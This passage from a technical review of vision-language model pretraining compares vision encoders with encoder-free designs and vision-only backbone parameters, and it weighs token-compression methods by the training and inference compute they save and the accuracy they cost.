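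The table shows VQA accuracy when pretraining the encoder took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The 4-billion-parameter models had a total budget of 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

| Encoder | VQA, 1.7-billion backbone | VQA, 4-billion backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the backbone only | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| WebSSL | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Cap | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| CapPa | 47.2 | not tested |
| MetaCLIP, then frozen | 45.5 | not tested |

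None of the methods clearly beat an encoder trained only with the backbone. At the larger size, all three methods tested scored three to five points lower, partly because the encoder's own training took 27% of the smaller total budget, compared with 15% for the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone. In the smaller models, raising the encoder's share of the budget to 60% lowered both VQA and text scores.

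Freezing the MetaCLIP encoder saved its backward pass but lowered VQA accuracy by two points.

In the comparison that does not count the encoder's earlier training, Brown and colleagues gave every model the same 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs of joint training. They first trained MetaCLIP encoders for between 1.4 × 10²¹ and 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Longer training raised the encoders' accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 80.4% to 84.4%. It did not raise VQA accuracy, which was 43.2% after the shortest training and 41.6% after the longest. An encoder with no earlier training reached 43.5%.

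WebSSL scored lowest of the four methods on ImageNet, which tests object recognition, but highest on visual question answering (VQA). How well an encoder recognises objects is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be.

Even the longest MetaCLIP training took less than 40% of the compute behind SigLIP 2, so a released encoder could still help. But a company that trains its own encoder on the same kind of images it will use later has little reason to train it in a separate stage. DeepSeek might have been able to skip that stage for V4.1-Flash.

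### Removing the encoder

An encoder-free model lacks both the vision-only parameters and the earlier training, and this lowered accuracy more than lacking the earlier training alone. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the encoder-free model scored 39.0% on VQA, compared with 44.4% for a model whose encoder had trained with the backbone. A model can score 28% without the pictures, so the encoder-free model's gain over that baseline was about a third smaller.

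One possible reason is that the encoder-free model is smaller, since it lacks the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters. To test this, Brown and colleagues added the same number of parameters to its backbone, where text and image tokens share them.

| Model | Extra parameters | VQA | Charts and written text only | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With encoder | 0.4 billion, vision only | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
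| Encoder-free | None | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Encoder-free, wider | 0.4 billion, shared | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Encoder-free, deeper | 0.4 billion, shared | 38.7 | 26.3 | 51.2 |
| Encoder-free, wider and deeper | 0.4 billion, shared | 38.8 | 25.1 | 51.4 |

The extra shared parameters raised text scores slightly and did not improve VQA scores. But a larger backbone uses more compute per token, so these models trained on fewer tokens than the others. In a second test, all the models trained on the same number of tokens. The encoder-free model then matched the model with an encoder when it had about 0.8 billion extra shared parameters, twice as many as the encoder has. It used a third more compute and scored a point higher on text. Shared parameters can replace an encoder, but they take more compute to improve vision alone.

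Even a tiny encoder with 46 million parameters scored 41.1%, which closes about 40% of the gap. A larger backbone also does not seem to need a larger encoder. On a 6.4-billion-parameter backbone, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters scored 53.1% and one with 1.7 billion scored 52.8%.

To estimate how much compute an encoder saves, Brown and colleagues trained backbones of five sizes, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to each design:

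- with an encoder: VQA = 13.7 + 4.40 ln N + 5.25 ln D
- encoder-free: VQA = 10.8 + 4.40 ln N + 4.75 ln D

N is the number of backbone parameters without the token table, and D is the compute expressed as text tokens, both in billions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, N is 1.4, and with D = 90 the formula gives the encoder-free model a score of 33.7%. The model with an encoder reaches the same score at D = 34, so the encoder-free model needs about 2.7 times as much compute. Across the three largest backbones, this factor is between 2.6 and 3.1. For the loss on captions, the factor is between 2.4 and 3.8, and for the loss on text it is about 1, where the encoder makes no difference.

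### Vision-only parameters inside the backbone

An encoder processes image tokens before they meet any text. Brown and colleagues tested whether this position matters by moving the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters into the backbone, a design they call "in-fusion". In the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, which has 28 layers, it works as follows:

1. A single matrix converts each patch into a vector, as in an encoder-free model.
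2. In each of the first eight layers, the attention step multiplies every token's vector by shared matrices. Image tokens also pass through a second, vision-only set of matrices, and the model adds the two results:

   output = Wz + m × ΔWz

Here z is the token's vector, W is a shared matrix, ΔW is its vision-only counterpart, and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. Attention runs once over all tokens, so text and image tokens can still exchange information. In the feed-forward step, each image token also passes through the shared network and a vision-only network, and the model adds both outputs to the token's vector. From the ninth layer on, all tokens use only the shared parameters.

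The vision-only parts contribute nothing at the start of training because the matrices that produce their output begin at zero. The model starts as a plain encoder-free model and learns to use the vision-only parts during training. Text-only prompts never pass through them. About 100 million of the vision-only parameters are in the attention matrices and 300 million are in the feed-forward networks.

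Tong and colleagues replace the shared feed-forward network with separate ones for text and images. Here the image tokens also use the shared parameters, so they can draw on whatever those parameters have learned from text.

The choice of layers mattered. Brown and colleagues compared placements using a simpler version that adds only feed-forward networks, because a developer can narrow these to fit any number of layers within the same total. All the models in the table trained with 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

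| Position of the extra 0.4 billion parameters | Tokens that use them | VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder before the backbone | Images | 44.4 |
| First eight layers | Images | 45.0 |
| Every layer | Images | 39.4 |
| Eight layers spread evenly | Images | 37.6 |
| Last eight layers | Images | 35.1 |
| First eight layers, as an added network | All | 42.3 |
| First eight layers, as a wider shared network | All | 40.1 |
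| No extra parameters | – | 39.0 |

Only the early placement matched the encoder, and placing the parameters in the last eight layers was worse than leaving them out. Brown and colleagues suggest that image tokens benefit most from their own processing while they are still close to raw pixels. Measurements inside the trained models fit this explanation. With vision-only parameters in the first eight layers, the image tokens' vectors change mostly in those layers. In the encoder-free model they keep changing until about layer 13, so visual processing takes up layers that are also needed for text.

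The evidence for reserving the parameters for images is weaker than for placing them early. When all tokens could use the added network, VQA accuracy was 2.7 points lower at the budget in the table but only 1.3 points lower with twice the compute, and single runs can differ by almost that much by chance. Text scores were also slightly higher when text could use the network.

With longer training, the full version, which includes the attention matrices, scored about as well as the encoder. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and 1.7 billion parameters, it scored 49.2%, compared with 48.9% for the encoder and 44.8% for the encoder-free model. At 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs and 4 billion parameters, the scores were 54.3%, 54.5% and 51.7%, in the same order. All of these backbones are dense. In a mixture of experts, the vision-only networks could become experts that only image tokens use, but Brown and colleagues leave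 that to later work.

### Adding vision to a finished language model

Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from the language model they had trained on a trillion text tokens. They continued training on 70% text and 30% image-text data, giving each design the same additional compute. They did not count the compute used earlier to train the MetaCLIP encoder.

| Vision design | VQA | Text benchmarks |
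|---|---|---|
| Vision-only parameters in the first eight layers | 50.1 | 56.4 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 48.6 | 56.7 |
| Separate image copy of the first eight layers | 48.5 | 56.7 |
| MetaCLIP encoder | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| Separate image copy of every layer | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Encoder-free | 39.8 | 56.6 |

A text-only model with the same compute scored 57.3% on the text benchmarks, so every design lost less than a point of language ability.

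The pretrained MetaCLIP encoder did worse than an encoder that started with random parameters, even though the comparison did not count MetaCLIP's pretraining. Tuning the learning rate narrowed the gap but did not close it. Brown and colleagues suspect that an encoder trained to match captions misses fine visual detail, and that a language model already reliant on text does little to correct this. An encoder that starts with random parameters can adapt to the language model from its first update.

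Copying every layer for images gave the model 3.5 times as many vision-only parameters as copying eight layers, but the model scored lower. This agrees with the placement test, in which extra parameters in late layers did not help.

Including images from the start of training matters more for models without a vision encoder. When images were included from the start, the encoder-free model scored 45.4% and the model with an encoder scored 49.3%. Adding images to a finished language model instead lowered these scores by 5.6 and 0.7 points, respectively.

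### The disagreement with Shukor and colleagues

In 2025, Shukor and colleagues found no advantage in having an encoder. When they trained models from scratch with equal compute, those without an encoder did as well as those with one, and slightly better at small sizes. Loss fell at almost the same rate for both designs as compute increased. They also fine-tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The encoder-free model averaged 47.6% across five tests, and the one with an encoder averaged 46.8%. The encoder-free model led by 2.3 points on a test of reading text in pictures, where Brown and colleagues would expect the encoder to do best.

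Brown and colleagues think the encoder in that study learned too slowly. Shukor and colleagues report trying a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the backbone's learning rate for encoders trained from scratch, but not the full rate. Brown and colleagues ran the full rate and two of the lower ones on a backbone of about one billion parameters with 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs:

| Model | Encoder's learning rate, relative to the backbone's | Caption loss | VQA |
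|---|---|---|---|
| With encoder | 1 | 1.096 | 36.3 |
| With encoder | 0.1 | 1.211 | 32.8 |
| With encoder | 0.01 | 1.230 | 31.2 |
| Encoder-free | – | 1.243 | 31.0 |

At a hundredth of the full rate, the encoder's advantage almost disappeared.

Their second objection is that the scaling laws of Shukor and colleagues are based on an averaged loss, in which most of an encoder's benefit doesn't show up. The average includes plain text, where an encoder can't affect the loss much, and illustrated documents, where it barely affected the loss in the runs by Brown and colleagues.

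Averaging cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Shukor and colleagues also plot the caption loss separately, and the encoder-free models were slightly ahead on that too. Brown and colleagues reproduced this result when they combined the lowest learning rate in the table with original web captions. The encoder-free model's caption loss was then 0.04 to 0.07 lower at both sizes they tested.

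That makes the learning rate the most likely cause, but lowering it had opposite effects in two experiments. When Shukor and colleagues lowered the encoder's rate from a tenth to a hundredth of the backbone's, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 34.8% to 38.8%. When Brown and colleagues made the same change, accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Something else must also differ between the two setups, possibly the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter updates. The most direct check would be to retrain one of the original models with the encoder at the full rate, which would take about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs for 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

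The same doubt applies to other findings by Shukor and colleagues until someone runs that test. They report that encoder-free models stayed ahead at every image size from 112 to 336 pixels a side, and also when both designs had the same total number of parameters. An encoder that learned too slowly would have been at a disadvantage in those comparisons too.

### Whether encoder-free models catch up

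Chen and colleagues agree that encoder-free models start behind, but predict that these models will catch up with more compute. They trained mixture-of-experts backbones of eleven sizes, from 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters, on equal parts text and image-text data. In one series, they continued to train the SigLIP 2 encoder with the backbone. The other series had no encoder. Both received one token for every 32 × 32 pixels.

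The two designs had almost the same loss on plain text. For text that accompanies images, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget:

loss = E + K ÷ C^γ

C is the compute the backbone uses on image-text data, E is the lowest possible loss, and γ measures how fast the loss falls as C grows. The encoder-free models had a higher loss throughout, but their loss fell faster, with a γ of 0.378 compared with 0.300 for the models with SigLIP 2. At the largest fitted budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, the encoder-free design needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If both curves continue, they cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an estimated range of 4 × 10²¹ to 10²², and large companies use hundreds of times more compute than that.

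The prediction depends on both designs having the same E, which would mean that encoder-free models eventually learn everything an encoder provides. If encoder-free models have a higher E, they may never catch up. Brown and colleagues fitted E separately for each design in their own formula for caption loss and got 0.59 with an encoder and 0.70 without one. Neither value is reliable, because E describes models far larger than any in the experiments. Chen and colleagues assume a common E partly because six budgets are too few to estimate a separate E for each design.

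The crossing point also varies by task. Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up first on science and mathematics problems, where the pictures are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams, and then on charts. They expect these models to catch up much later on captioning, screenshots and reading text in images, which depend more on detailed vision.

This may explain why models with an encoder stayed ahead in runs by Brown and colleagues that went past the predicted crossing point. Their image-text data consists entirely of captioned pictures. Their largest run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly 9 × 10²¹ on image-text sequences. The model with an encoder scored 54.6% on VQA and the encoder-free one 49.1%, almost the same gap as at an eighth of the compute. In their 4-billion-parameter models, however, the gap shrank from 6.8 to 2.8 points as compute rose tenfold. Their results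 therefore do not settle whether encoder-free models catch up.

Chen and colleagues also studied how an encoder-free model learns to use images. In a model with 8 billion total parameters, the loss on image-text data fell slowly at first and then sharply. During the sharp drop, the share of attention going to image tokens in layer 12 rose from 0.22 to 0.65. Their explanation is that only text has a loss, so the model learns from image tokens only when text tokens draw on them. Raw patches contain little useful information at first, so text tokens draw on them little and they improve slowly. A pretrained encoder avoids this slow start. The same mechanism could explain why encoder-free models do so badly when images are added to a trained language model, which can already predict much of a caption without the picture.

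Leaving out the encoder also changes the best size of the backbone. For text about images, the compute-optimal number of FLOPs per token grew as C^0.57 without an encoder and C^0.46 with one, where C is training compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best backbone would be about 14 times larger without an encoder and about 8 times larger with one. To reach the same loss, the encoder-free model used about 25% more FLOPs per token, and the developer would need the extra FLOPs again each time a customer uses the model.

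### What removing the encoder saves

The strongest practical argument for an encoder-free model concerns large pictures. Brown and colleagues tested a four-layer network, similar to Inkling's, on 640-pixel pictures. It scored 40.2% on VQA, the same as a model whose encoder processed 224-pixel pictures, so it needed about eight times as many pixels to get the same score. With 448-pixel pictures and four times as many tokens in fine-tuning and testing, the model with an encoder scored 46.5%.

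The small four-layer network still takes less compute to train than a separate encoder. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters would process 1,600 patches if it cut a 640-pixel picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Training it would take 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per picture, more than the 2.2 × 10¹² that the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone uses on 256 tokens. The four-layer network has only 44 million parameters.

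Trained models also respond faster without an encoder, because the backbone doesn't have to wait for it. With 16 simultaneous requests, each containing a 448-pixel picture, the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 210 milliseconds to produce its first token with an encoder, 182 with vision-only parameters in its first eight layers, and 146 without either. Training time differed by about 3% for a 4-billion-parameter backbone at equal FLOPs.

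Removing the encoder saves very little compute for the largest models. Kimi K3 uses 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, and an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters adds 2.4 × 10⁹ per patch, or 0.4%. Merging patches into fewer tokens raises this share, because the encoder processes every patch before the merge. DeepSeek merges nine patches into each token, and the V4.1-Flash encoder adds about 22% to the compute for an image token while the encoder is training. Vision-only parameters in the backbone would process one merged token instead of nine patches and add about 2.5%, if they work as well on merged patches as on the 14-pixel patches that Brown and colleagues used.

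## How to spend less compute per image

Developers can use less compute to train on an image by giving the backbone fewer tokens for it. Most published "token compression" methods instead shorten the input to an already trained model, which makes the model faster to use but saves no training compute.

| Technique | Saves training compute in the backbone | Saves training compute in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
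| Larger patches | Yes | Yes |
| Lower resolution, for all or part of training | Yes | Yes |
| Packing pictures of different sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Dropping repeated patches before the encoder | Yes | Yes |
| Merging neighbouring tokens after the encoder | Yes | No |
| Pooling video frames after the encoder | Yes | No |
| Learned compressor between encoder and backbone | Yes | No |
| Pruning a finished model | No | No |

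### Larger patches and merged neighbours

The 32 × 32 patches in *NeoMME* produce about a quarter as many tokens as 16 × 16 patches, but each token has to represent more colour values. A 14 × 14 patch has 588 colour values, a 32 × 32 patch has 3,072, and the 48 × 48 squares in Google's encoder-free Gemma 4 model have 6,912. A backbone of width 2,048 cannot keep all the values of the larger patches, so its input layer has to learn which differences between pixels matter.

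Merging starts from small patches and combines them later. Kimi Team's *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier model from Moonshot AI, describes a common version:

1. The encoder processes the patches and outputs one vector for each.
2. The model joins the four vectors of each 2 × 2 block end to end into one vector that is four times as long.
3. A two-layer network converts the long vector to the width of the backbone.

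The model loses information only in the last step, and training can adjust what it keeps. Averaging the four vectors needs no extra parameters but erases the differences between them.

In the example of one billion captioned pictures, merging turns 256 tokens per picture into 64. Each example shrinks from 306 tokens to 114, and the total for the backbone falls from 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (114 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs

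This saves 63%. With the original compute budget, the developer could train on 2.7 billion pictures instead of one billion. Merging again, from 64 tokens to 16, would save only another 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, because the captions take 0.9 × 10²¹ however few tokens each picture uses.

The encoder also limits the saving. The table gives the compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, for a billion pictures with a 417-million-parameter encoder that trains along with the backbone. The pictures are 448 × 448 pixels, except in the last row, where they are 224 × 224.

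| Design | Patches in the encoder | Tokens in the backbone | Backbone | Encoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-pixel patches, no merging | 1,024 | 1,024 | 19.33 | 2.56 | 21.89 |
| 14-pixel patches, 2 × 2 merging | 1,024 | 256 | 5.51 | 2.56 | 8.07 |
| 28-pixel patches, no merging | 256 | 256 | 5.51 | 0.64 | 6.15 |
| 14-pixel patches, 4 × 4 merging | 1,024 | 64 | 2.05 | 2.56 | 4.61 |
| 224-pixel picture, 2 × 2 merging | 256 | 64 | 2.05 | 0.64 | 2.69 |

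Using larger patches takes 24% less compute than 2 × 2 merging for the same 256 tokens, but the encoder processes the picture in coarser pieces. With 4 × 4 merging, the encoder takes more compute than the backbone.

### Four video frames in one

Consecutive video frames are often nearly the same. *Kimi K2.5* describes an encoder that processes up to four frames as one sequence, so each patch can use information from the same spot in neighbouring frames. The model then averages the vectors at each position across the frames and passes one frame's worth of tokens to the backbone.

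An hour of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame comes to 921,600 tokens. Averaging reduces that to 230,400, which cuts the compute needed to train the 3-billion-parameter model on it from 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 4.1 × 10¹⁵. The encoder still processes every patch, and its sequences are four times as long, so comparing patches with one another adds about 15% to its compute instead of 4%. Averaging could blur movement, but the encoder has already exchanged information between the frames, so the vectors can record what moved. Moonshot AI credits this exchange with a better understanding of fast motion.

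### Resolution caps and packing

A cap on resolution limits the number of tokens from large pictures. *PixelPrune* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) reports that an average page in DocVQA, a test with questions about scanned documents, measures 1,775 × 2,082 pixels. That is over 14,000 patches, or roughly 3,600 tokens after 2 × 2 merging. A cap of 1,024 tokens would reduce the backbone's compute for the image by 72%, but the developer would have to shrink each side of the page to 53% of its length, and a letter 20 pixels high would become 11 pixels high.

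*NeoMME* varies the cap during training so that the model does not adapt too closely to one resolution.

Resizing every image to one shape wastes compute on small images. A 50 × 20 pixel image would take 576 tokens in LLaVA-v1.5, but only eight if it were cut into 14-pixel patches at its original size. Keeping original sizes, however, puts images of different lengths in the same batch, and padding them all to the longest adds empty positions that the hardware still processes. If four images have 64, 256, 400 and 1,024 patches, padding turns 1,744 patches into 4,096 positions.

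Packing lays the patches of all four pictures end to end in one sequence of 1,744 positions, which is 57% shorter, without discarding any detail. An attention mask keeps the pictures separate. Kimi-VL's encoder works this way, which also avoids cutting large pictures into crops and adding a shrunken copy of the whole.

### Low resolution first, high resolution last

A developer can also train mostly on small pictures and finish on large ones, as Brown and colleagues did when they raised the resolution for instruction tuning. The finishing stage can also belong to pre-training. Suppose 90% of the billion pictures have 256 tokens and the last 10% have 1,024. The average example then has

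0.9 × 306 + 0.1 × 1,074 = 383 tokens

and the run takes 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training on 1,024 tokens throughout would take 19.3 × 10²¹, nearly three times as much.

Most of the evidence for such schedules comes from training vision encoders on their own. *OpenVision* (2025) describes encoders trained in three stages, from very small crops up to 336 or 384 pixels. In one test setting, an encoder trained only at 84 × 84 pixels used about half the compute of OpenAI's CLIP, trained at 224 × 224, and did better. The full schedule up to 336 pixels beat CLIP at the same final resolution and was three times as efficient.

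*OpenVision 3* (2026) trains for about ten epochs at 128 pixels for each epoch at 224 or 256. An epoch is one pass over a fixed amount of data. A 128-pixel image has a quarter as many patches as a 256-pixel one, so ten epochs at 128 pixels plus one at 256 take about 32% of the compute of 11 epochs at 256. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) raises the resolution in smaller steps, from 98 to 154, 224, 336 and 448 pixels, but only in the last of its three training stages. The first two stay at 224 pixels.

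PS3, the method in *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (2025), trains an encoder on close-up regions of large pictures instead of processing each whole picture in full detail. The encoder learns to match regions with their captions, using 282 million pairs of regions and detailed captions from 75 million images. This takes 79 times less compute than training SigLIP, an earlier encoder, at the same resolution.

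Schedules for complete models are rarer. *FALCON* (2025) trains an image-reading model in four stages. The first stage uses small images and keeps the encoder and language model frozen. The second unfreezes everything but keeps the images small, and the last two use large images. The language model had already finished training on text, so this is weak evidence of how such a schedule would work when a model trains on text and images together from the start.

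### Learned compressors

Merging reduces the number of tokens by a fixed factor, so large pictures still produce more tokens than small ones. A learned compressor can instead output the same number for every picture. A common design uses a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, which gather information from all the encoder's outputs through attention. The backbone receives only the queries. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Progressive Consistency Distillation* (2025) compares several compressors of this general kind, including one with 256 queries and one that represents an image with two tokens.

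TokenPacker, another compressor, preserves spatial information. It shrinks the grid of patches and lets each remaining token draw only on the patches in its own square of the original grid. Going from 576 tokens to 36 means each token covers a 4 × 4 block of patches. For the billion pictures, this would cut the backbone's compute from 11.3 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

A compressor can also sit inside the encoder, where it reduces the compute used by later layers. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) combines such compression with patches of only 10 × 10 pixels. An image contains about twice as many of these as 14 × 14 patches, which gives the early layers finer detail.

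A compressor saves pre-training compute only if it sits before the backbone, unlike the one-token method of Zhang and colleagues.

### Dropping repeated patches

Documents and screenshots contain large areas of plain background. Wang and colleagues found that, depending on the test, only 22% to 71% of the patches in such images were unique and the rest were exact copies of other patches in the same image. *PixelPrune* drops many of these copies before the encoder processes them.

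One method scans the picture in blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and leaves out any block it can predict exactly from neighbours it has already scanned. If the blocks above and above-left are identical, it predicts that the current block matches the one on its left. If the blocks on the left and above-left are identical, it predicts a match with the block above. The remaining blocks keep their original coordinates, so the full picture could be rebuilt from them.

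This method reduces training compute because it needs no trained parameters and acts on raw pixels. Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on screenshots, starting from a text-only language model and keeping 40.8% of the patches. Training time fell from 49.1 to 25.3 hours, and peak memory fell by a third. On ScreenSpot V2, which tests whether a model can find a given item on a screen, the model scored 84.8%, compared with 81.8% for the model trained on all patches. On a harder version, they scored 31.4% and 31.5%.

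The method would save much less on the billion photographs, because camera noise makes exact copies rare. Wang and colleagues also treat near-copies as copies, but this can remove details that matter. With a loose limit on the average difference between blocks, accuracy on questions about charts fell from 78.8% to 43.5%. A limit on the largest difference at any pixel kept accuracy at 76.6%.

### Why most token compression leaves the training bill alone

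The survey *From Models to Systems* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn to compress during training from training-free methods, which prune or merge tokens when someone uses the model and leave its parameters unchanged. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 representative methods. Five need no training, three are trained together with the model from the start, three involve fine-tuning afterwards, and two use reinforcement learning.

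Researchers have practical reasons to work on finished models. They can test a training-free method on any released model without a large cluster, while a compressor built into training works only for the model it was trained with. Companies also pay to process image tokens each time a customer sends a picture, so making a model faster to use can be worth more to them than making it cheaper to train. *Towards Lossless Ultimate Vision Token Compression for VLMs* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that made the language-model part about twice as fast without retraining.

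These methods would be hard to use in pre-training. Many use a trained model's attention scores to choose which tokens to keep, but at the start of pre-training the scores carry no useful information. Reading the scores also requires storing them, which Flash Attention avoids doing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoViST*, describe a training-free method that works in three steps:

1. It picks a small set of image tokens that covers the different parts of the picture, with extra weight on parts related to the user's question.
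2. It assigns each dropped token to the most similar token that remains, and increases the weight of that token.
3. In every layer, it adjusts attention so that other tokens draw on the remaining ones in proportion to their weights and with their original positions.

On the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the method kept 99.9% of the original performance with 192 image tokens, 99.5% with 128 and 98.1% with 64, averaged over seven tests. With 64 image tokens and a 50-token question, the model processes 114 tokens instead of 626. Training still used all 576 image tokens for every picture.

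Methods that involve some training can compress further. *VisCo* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a few learned "memory" tokens after the image tokens and trains small adapters so that the memory tokens store the image's information. The unchanged model then answers questions using what these tokens stored in each layer. In LLaVA-1.5, this kept 91.8% of the original performance with 32 tokens and 85.3% with one, averaged over six tests. Two pruning methods kept 35.4% and 48.8% with one token. But like the one-token method of Zhang and colleagues, *VisCo* must run the full image through the backbone before compressing it, so it saves no pre-training compute either.

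### What compression loses

The percentage of its score that a model keeps makes losses look small, because part of that score does not depend on the picture. In *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 with no image tokens. It scored 37.7% on GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, and 41.7% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. With all its image tokens, it scored 62.0% and 58.2%.

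*CoViST* with 64 tokens lost 1.8 points on each test, which is 7% of what the picture had added on GQA and 11% on TextVQA. The gap between the two tests is much larger with stronger compression, as the same study's TokenPacker results show. The percentages in brackets give the share of the picture's benefit that remains.

| Image tokens | GQA | TextVQA | Backbone compute for a billion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
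| 576 | 62.0 (100%) | 58.2 (100%) | 11.3 × 10²¹ |
| 36 | 59.6 (90%) | 53.2 (70%) | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 16 | 58.9 (87%) | 52.5 (65%) | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | 56.2 (76%) | 49.2 (45%) | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 53.4 (65%) | 46.2 (27%) | 0.9 × 10²¹ |

With one-sixteenth as many tokens, the model lost a tenth of what it gained from photographs, but nearly a third of what it gained from pictures with writing. The compute column applies the sizes to the running example. The scores come from models that learned to use images after their language model had finished training, so the losses could differ if the compressor were part of pre-training.

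*QCPruner* (2026) explains why text in images suffers most. The words that answer a question often take up a small part of the image, and the model needs both those words and what surrounds them. Charts have the same problem because the answer may depend on a label or a thin line.

Dense pages of text are even harder to prune. *RTPrune* (2026) tested pruning methods on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from page images, and removed a quarter of the image tokens. Methods designed for general models did worse than removing tokens at random. Those methods select a few important or varied tokens, but on a full page nearly every token holds text that the model has to transcribe.

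Average scores can hide such losses. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) compares pruning methods on InternVL3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Keeping a third of the image tokens with DivPrune, which selects tokens that differ from one another, lowered the score on the text-reading test from 69.5 to 63.0 and on one mathematics test from 69.7 to 60.5. The score on a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture hardly changed. The instruction-following score rose from 72.2 to 79.7, which offsets much of the loss in an overall average. The average over the other eight tests fell by about four points.

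Shrinking the picture competes well with these methods on documents. Wang and colleagues compared resizing with *PixelPrune* at the same number of tokens, using Qwen3-VL models with two, four and eight billion parameters on seven document tests. The smallest model scored 68.3% with either method and 69.2% with the full picture. Resizing did much worse on screenshots. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 43.4% on the harder ScreenSpot test, and from 53.2% to 37.4% on scientific software, where *PixelPrune* kept only 26% of the tokens.

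*PixelPrune* also needed training to work on screenshots. Without training, accuracy on the same test fell to 36.5%. It recovered to 47.6% after the researchers fine-tuned the model to match its own answers on full pictures. Accuracy on computer-aided design software stayed ten points below the original, possibly because the training data had few examples of it.

### How many tokens a picture should get

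Li and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute at inference between a larger language model and more image tokens. They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1 to 576 tokens per picture and fitted the average error with

error = K ÷ (N^α × V^β) + D

where N is the number of parameters, V is the number of image tokens, D is the error that remains however large both become, and K is a constant. For nine tests, mostly of reasoning about pictures, α was 0.077 and β was 0.015. Halving the model raises the reducible part of the error by 5.5%, while halving the tokens raises it by only 1%.

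If the question has Q tokens, answering takes compute in proportion to N × (Q + V). Minimising the error at a fixed budget gives

best V = Q × β ÷ (α − β)

For a 50-token question, the estimated best number of image tokens is 12, close to the 16 that Li and colleagues found best. When the system has already processed and stored the question, one image token is enough. Both results favour using a larger language model with fewer image tokens.

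For tests of reading text, the exponents were 0.029 for model size (α) and 0.048 for tokens (β). Because β is larger than α, the best number of tokens under the formula is the most the encoder can supply, so no single number is best for both kinds of picture.

The 12 or 16 tokens don't carry over directly to pre-training, even though the same cost formula applies with a caption in place of the question. All the models started from language models that were already trained, and the study doesn't count the compute used to train the larger ones. It also measures models in use, not during training, so it doesn't show whether a model with a fixed training budget would learn more from many coarse images or from fewer detailed ones.

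Some research on vision models supports using far more detail than language models do. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) found that smaller patches kept improving accuracy across vision tasks, all the way down to a single pixel. At that size, a 224 × 224 picture becomes 50,176 tokens, and the billion-picture example would take 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly three times the compute used to train GPT-3. An earlier study, *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023), found that 6 × 6 pixel patches still brought small gains for a very large increase in compute, but 4 × 4 patches made the results worse. Both studies show that fine detail contains useful information, but neither involved language models, so they don't show whether it is worth the backbone's compute.

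Developers could avoid a single compromise by choosing the number of tokens for each kind of picture. Suppose 90% of the billion pictures are photographs with 64 tokens each and 10% are documents with 1,024. With 50-token captions throughout, the average example has

0.9 × 114 + 0.1 × 1,074 = 210 tokens

and the run takes 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is 31% less than giving every picture 256 tokens, although the documents get four times as many. About half of the compute goes to the documents, so the saving depends on keeping them a small part of the data.

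### Learning more from each caption

Another approach keeps the picture as it is and changes what the model learns from the caption. Web captions often contain words that have little to do with the picture, such as an address or a sports result. *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who checked 100 captions from a large web collection judged only 31.3% of the words to be about the picture. At that rate, the model in the running example processes 306 tokens to make about 16 predictions that depend on the picture.

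Their method, PRIOR, gives those predictions more weight in the loss. It first trains a text-only model on captions, without the pictures. This model then estimates the probability p of each caption token from the words before it. A token that the text-only model finds hard to predict gets a high weight, because the picture may be what makes it predictable:

weight = k × (1 − p) ÷ (sum of 1 − p over the caption)

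Here k is the number of tokens in the caption, so the weights average one and the loss keeps its usual size. If a caption has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, their weights are 0.25, 2 and 0.75.

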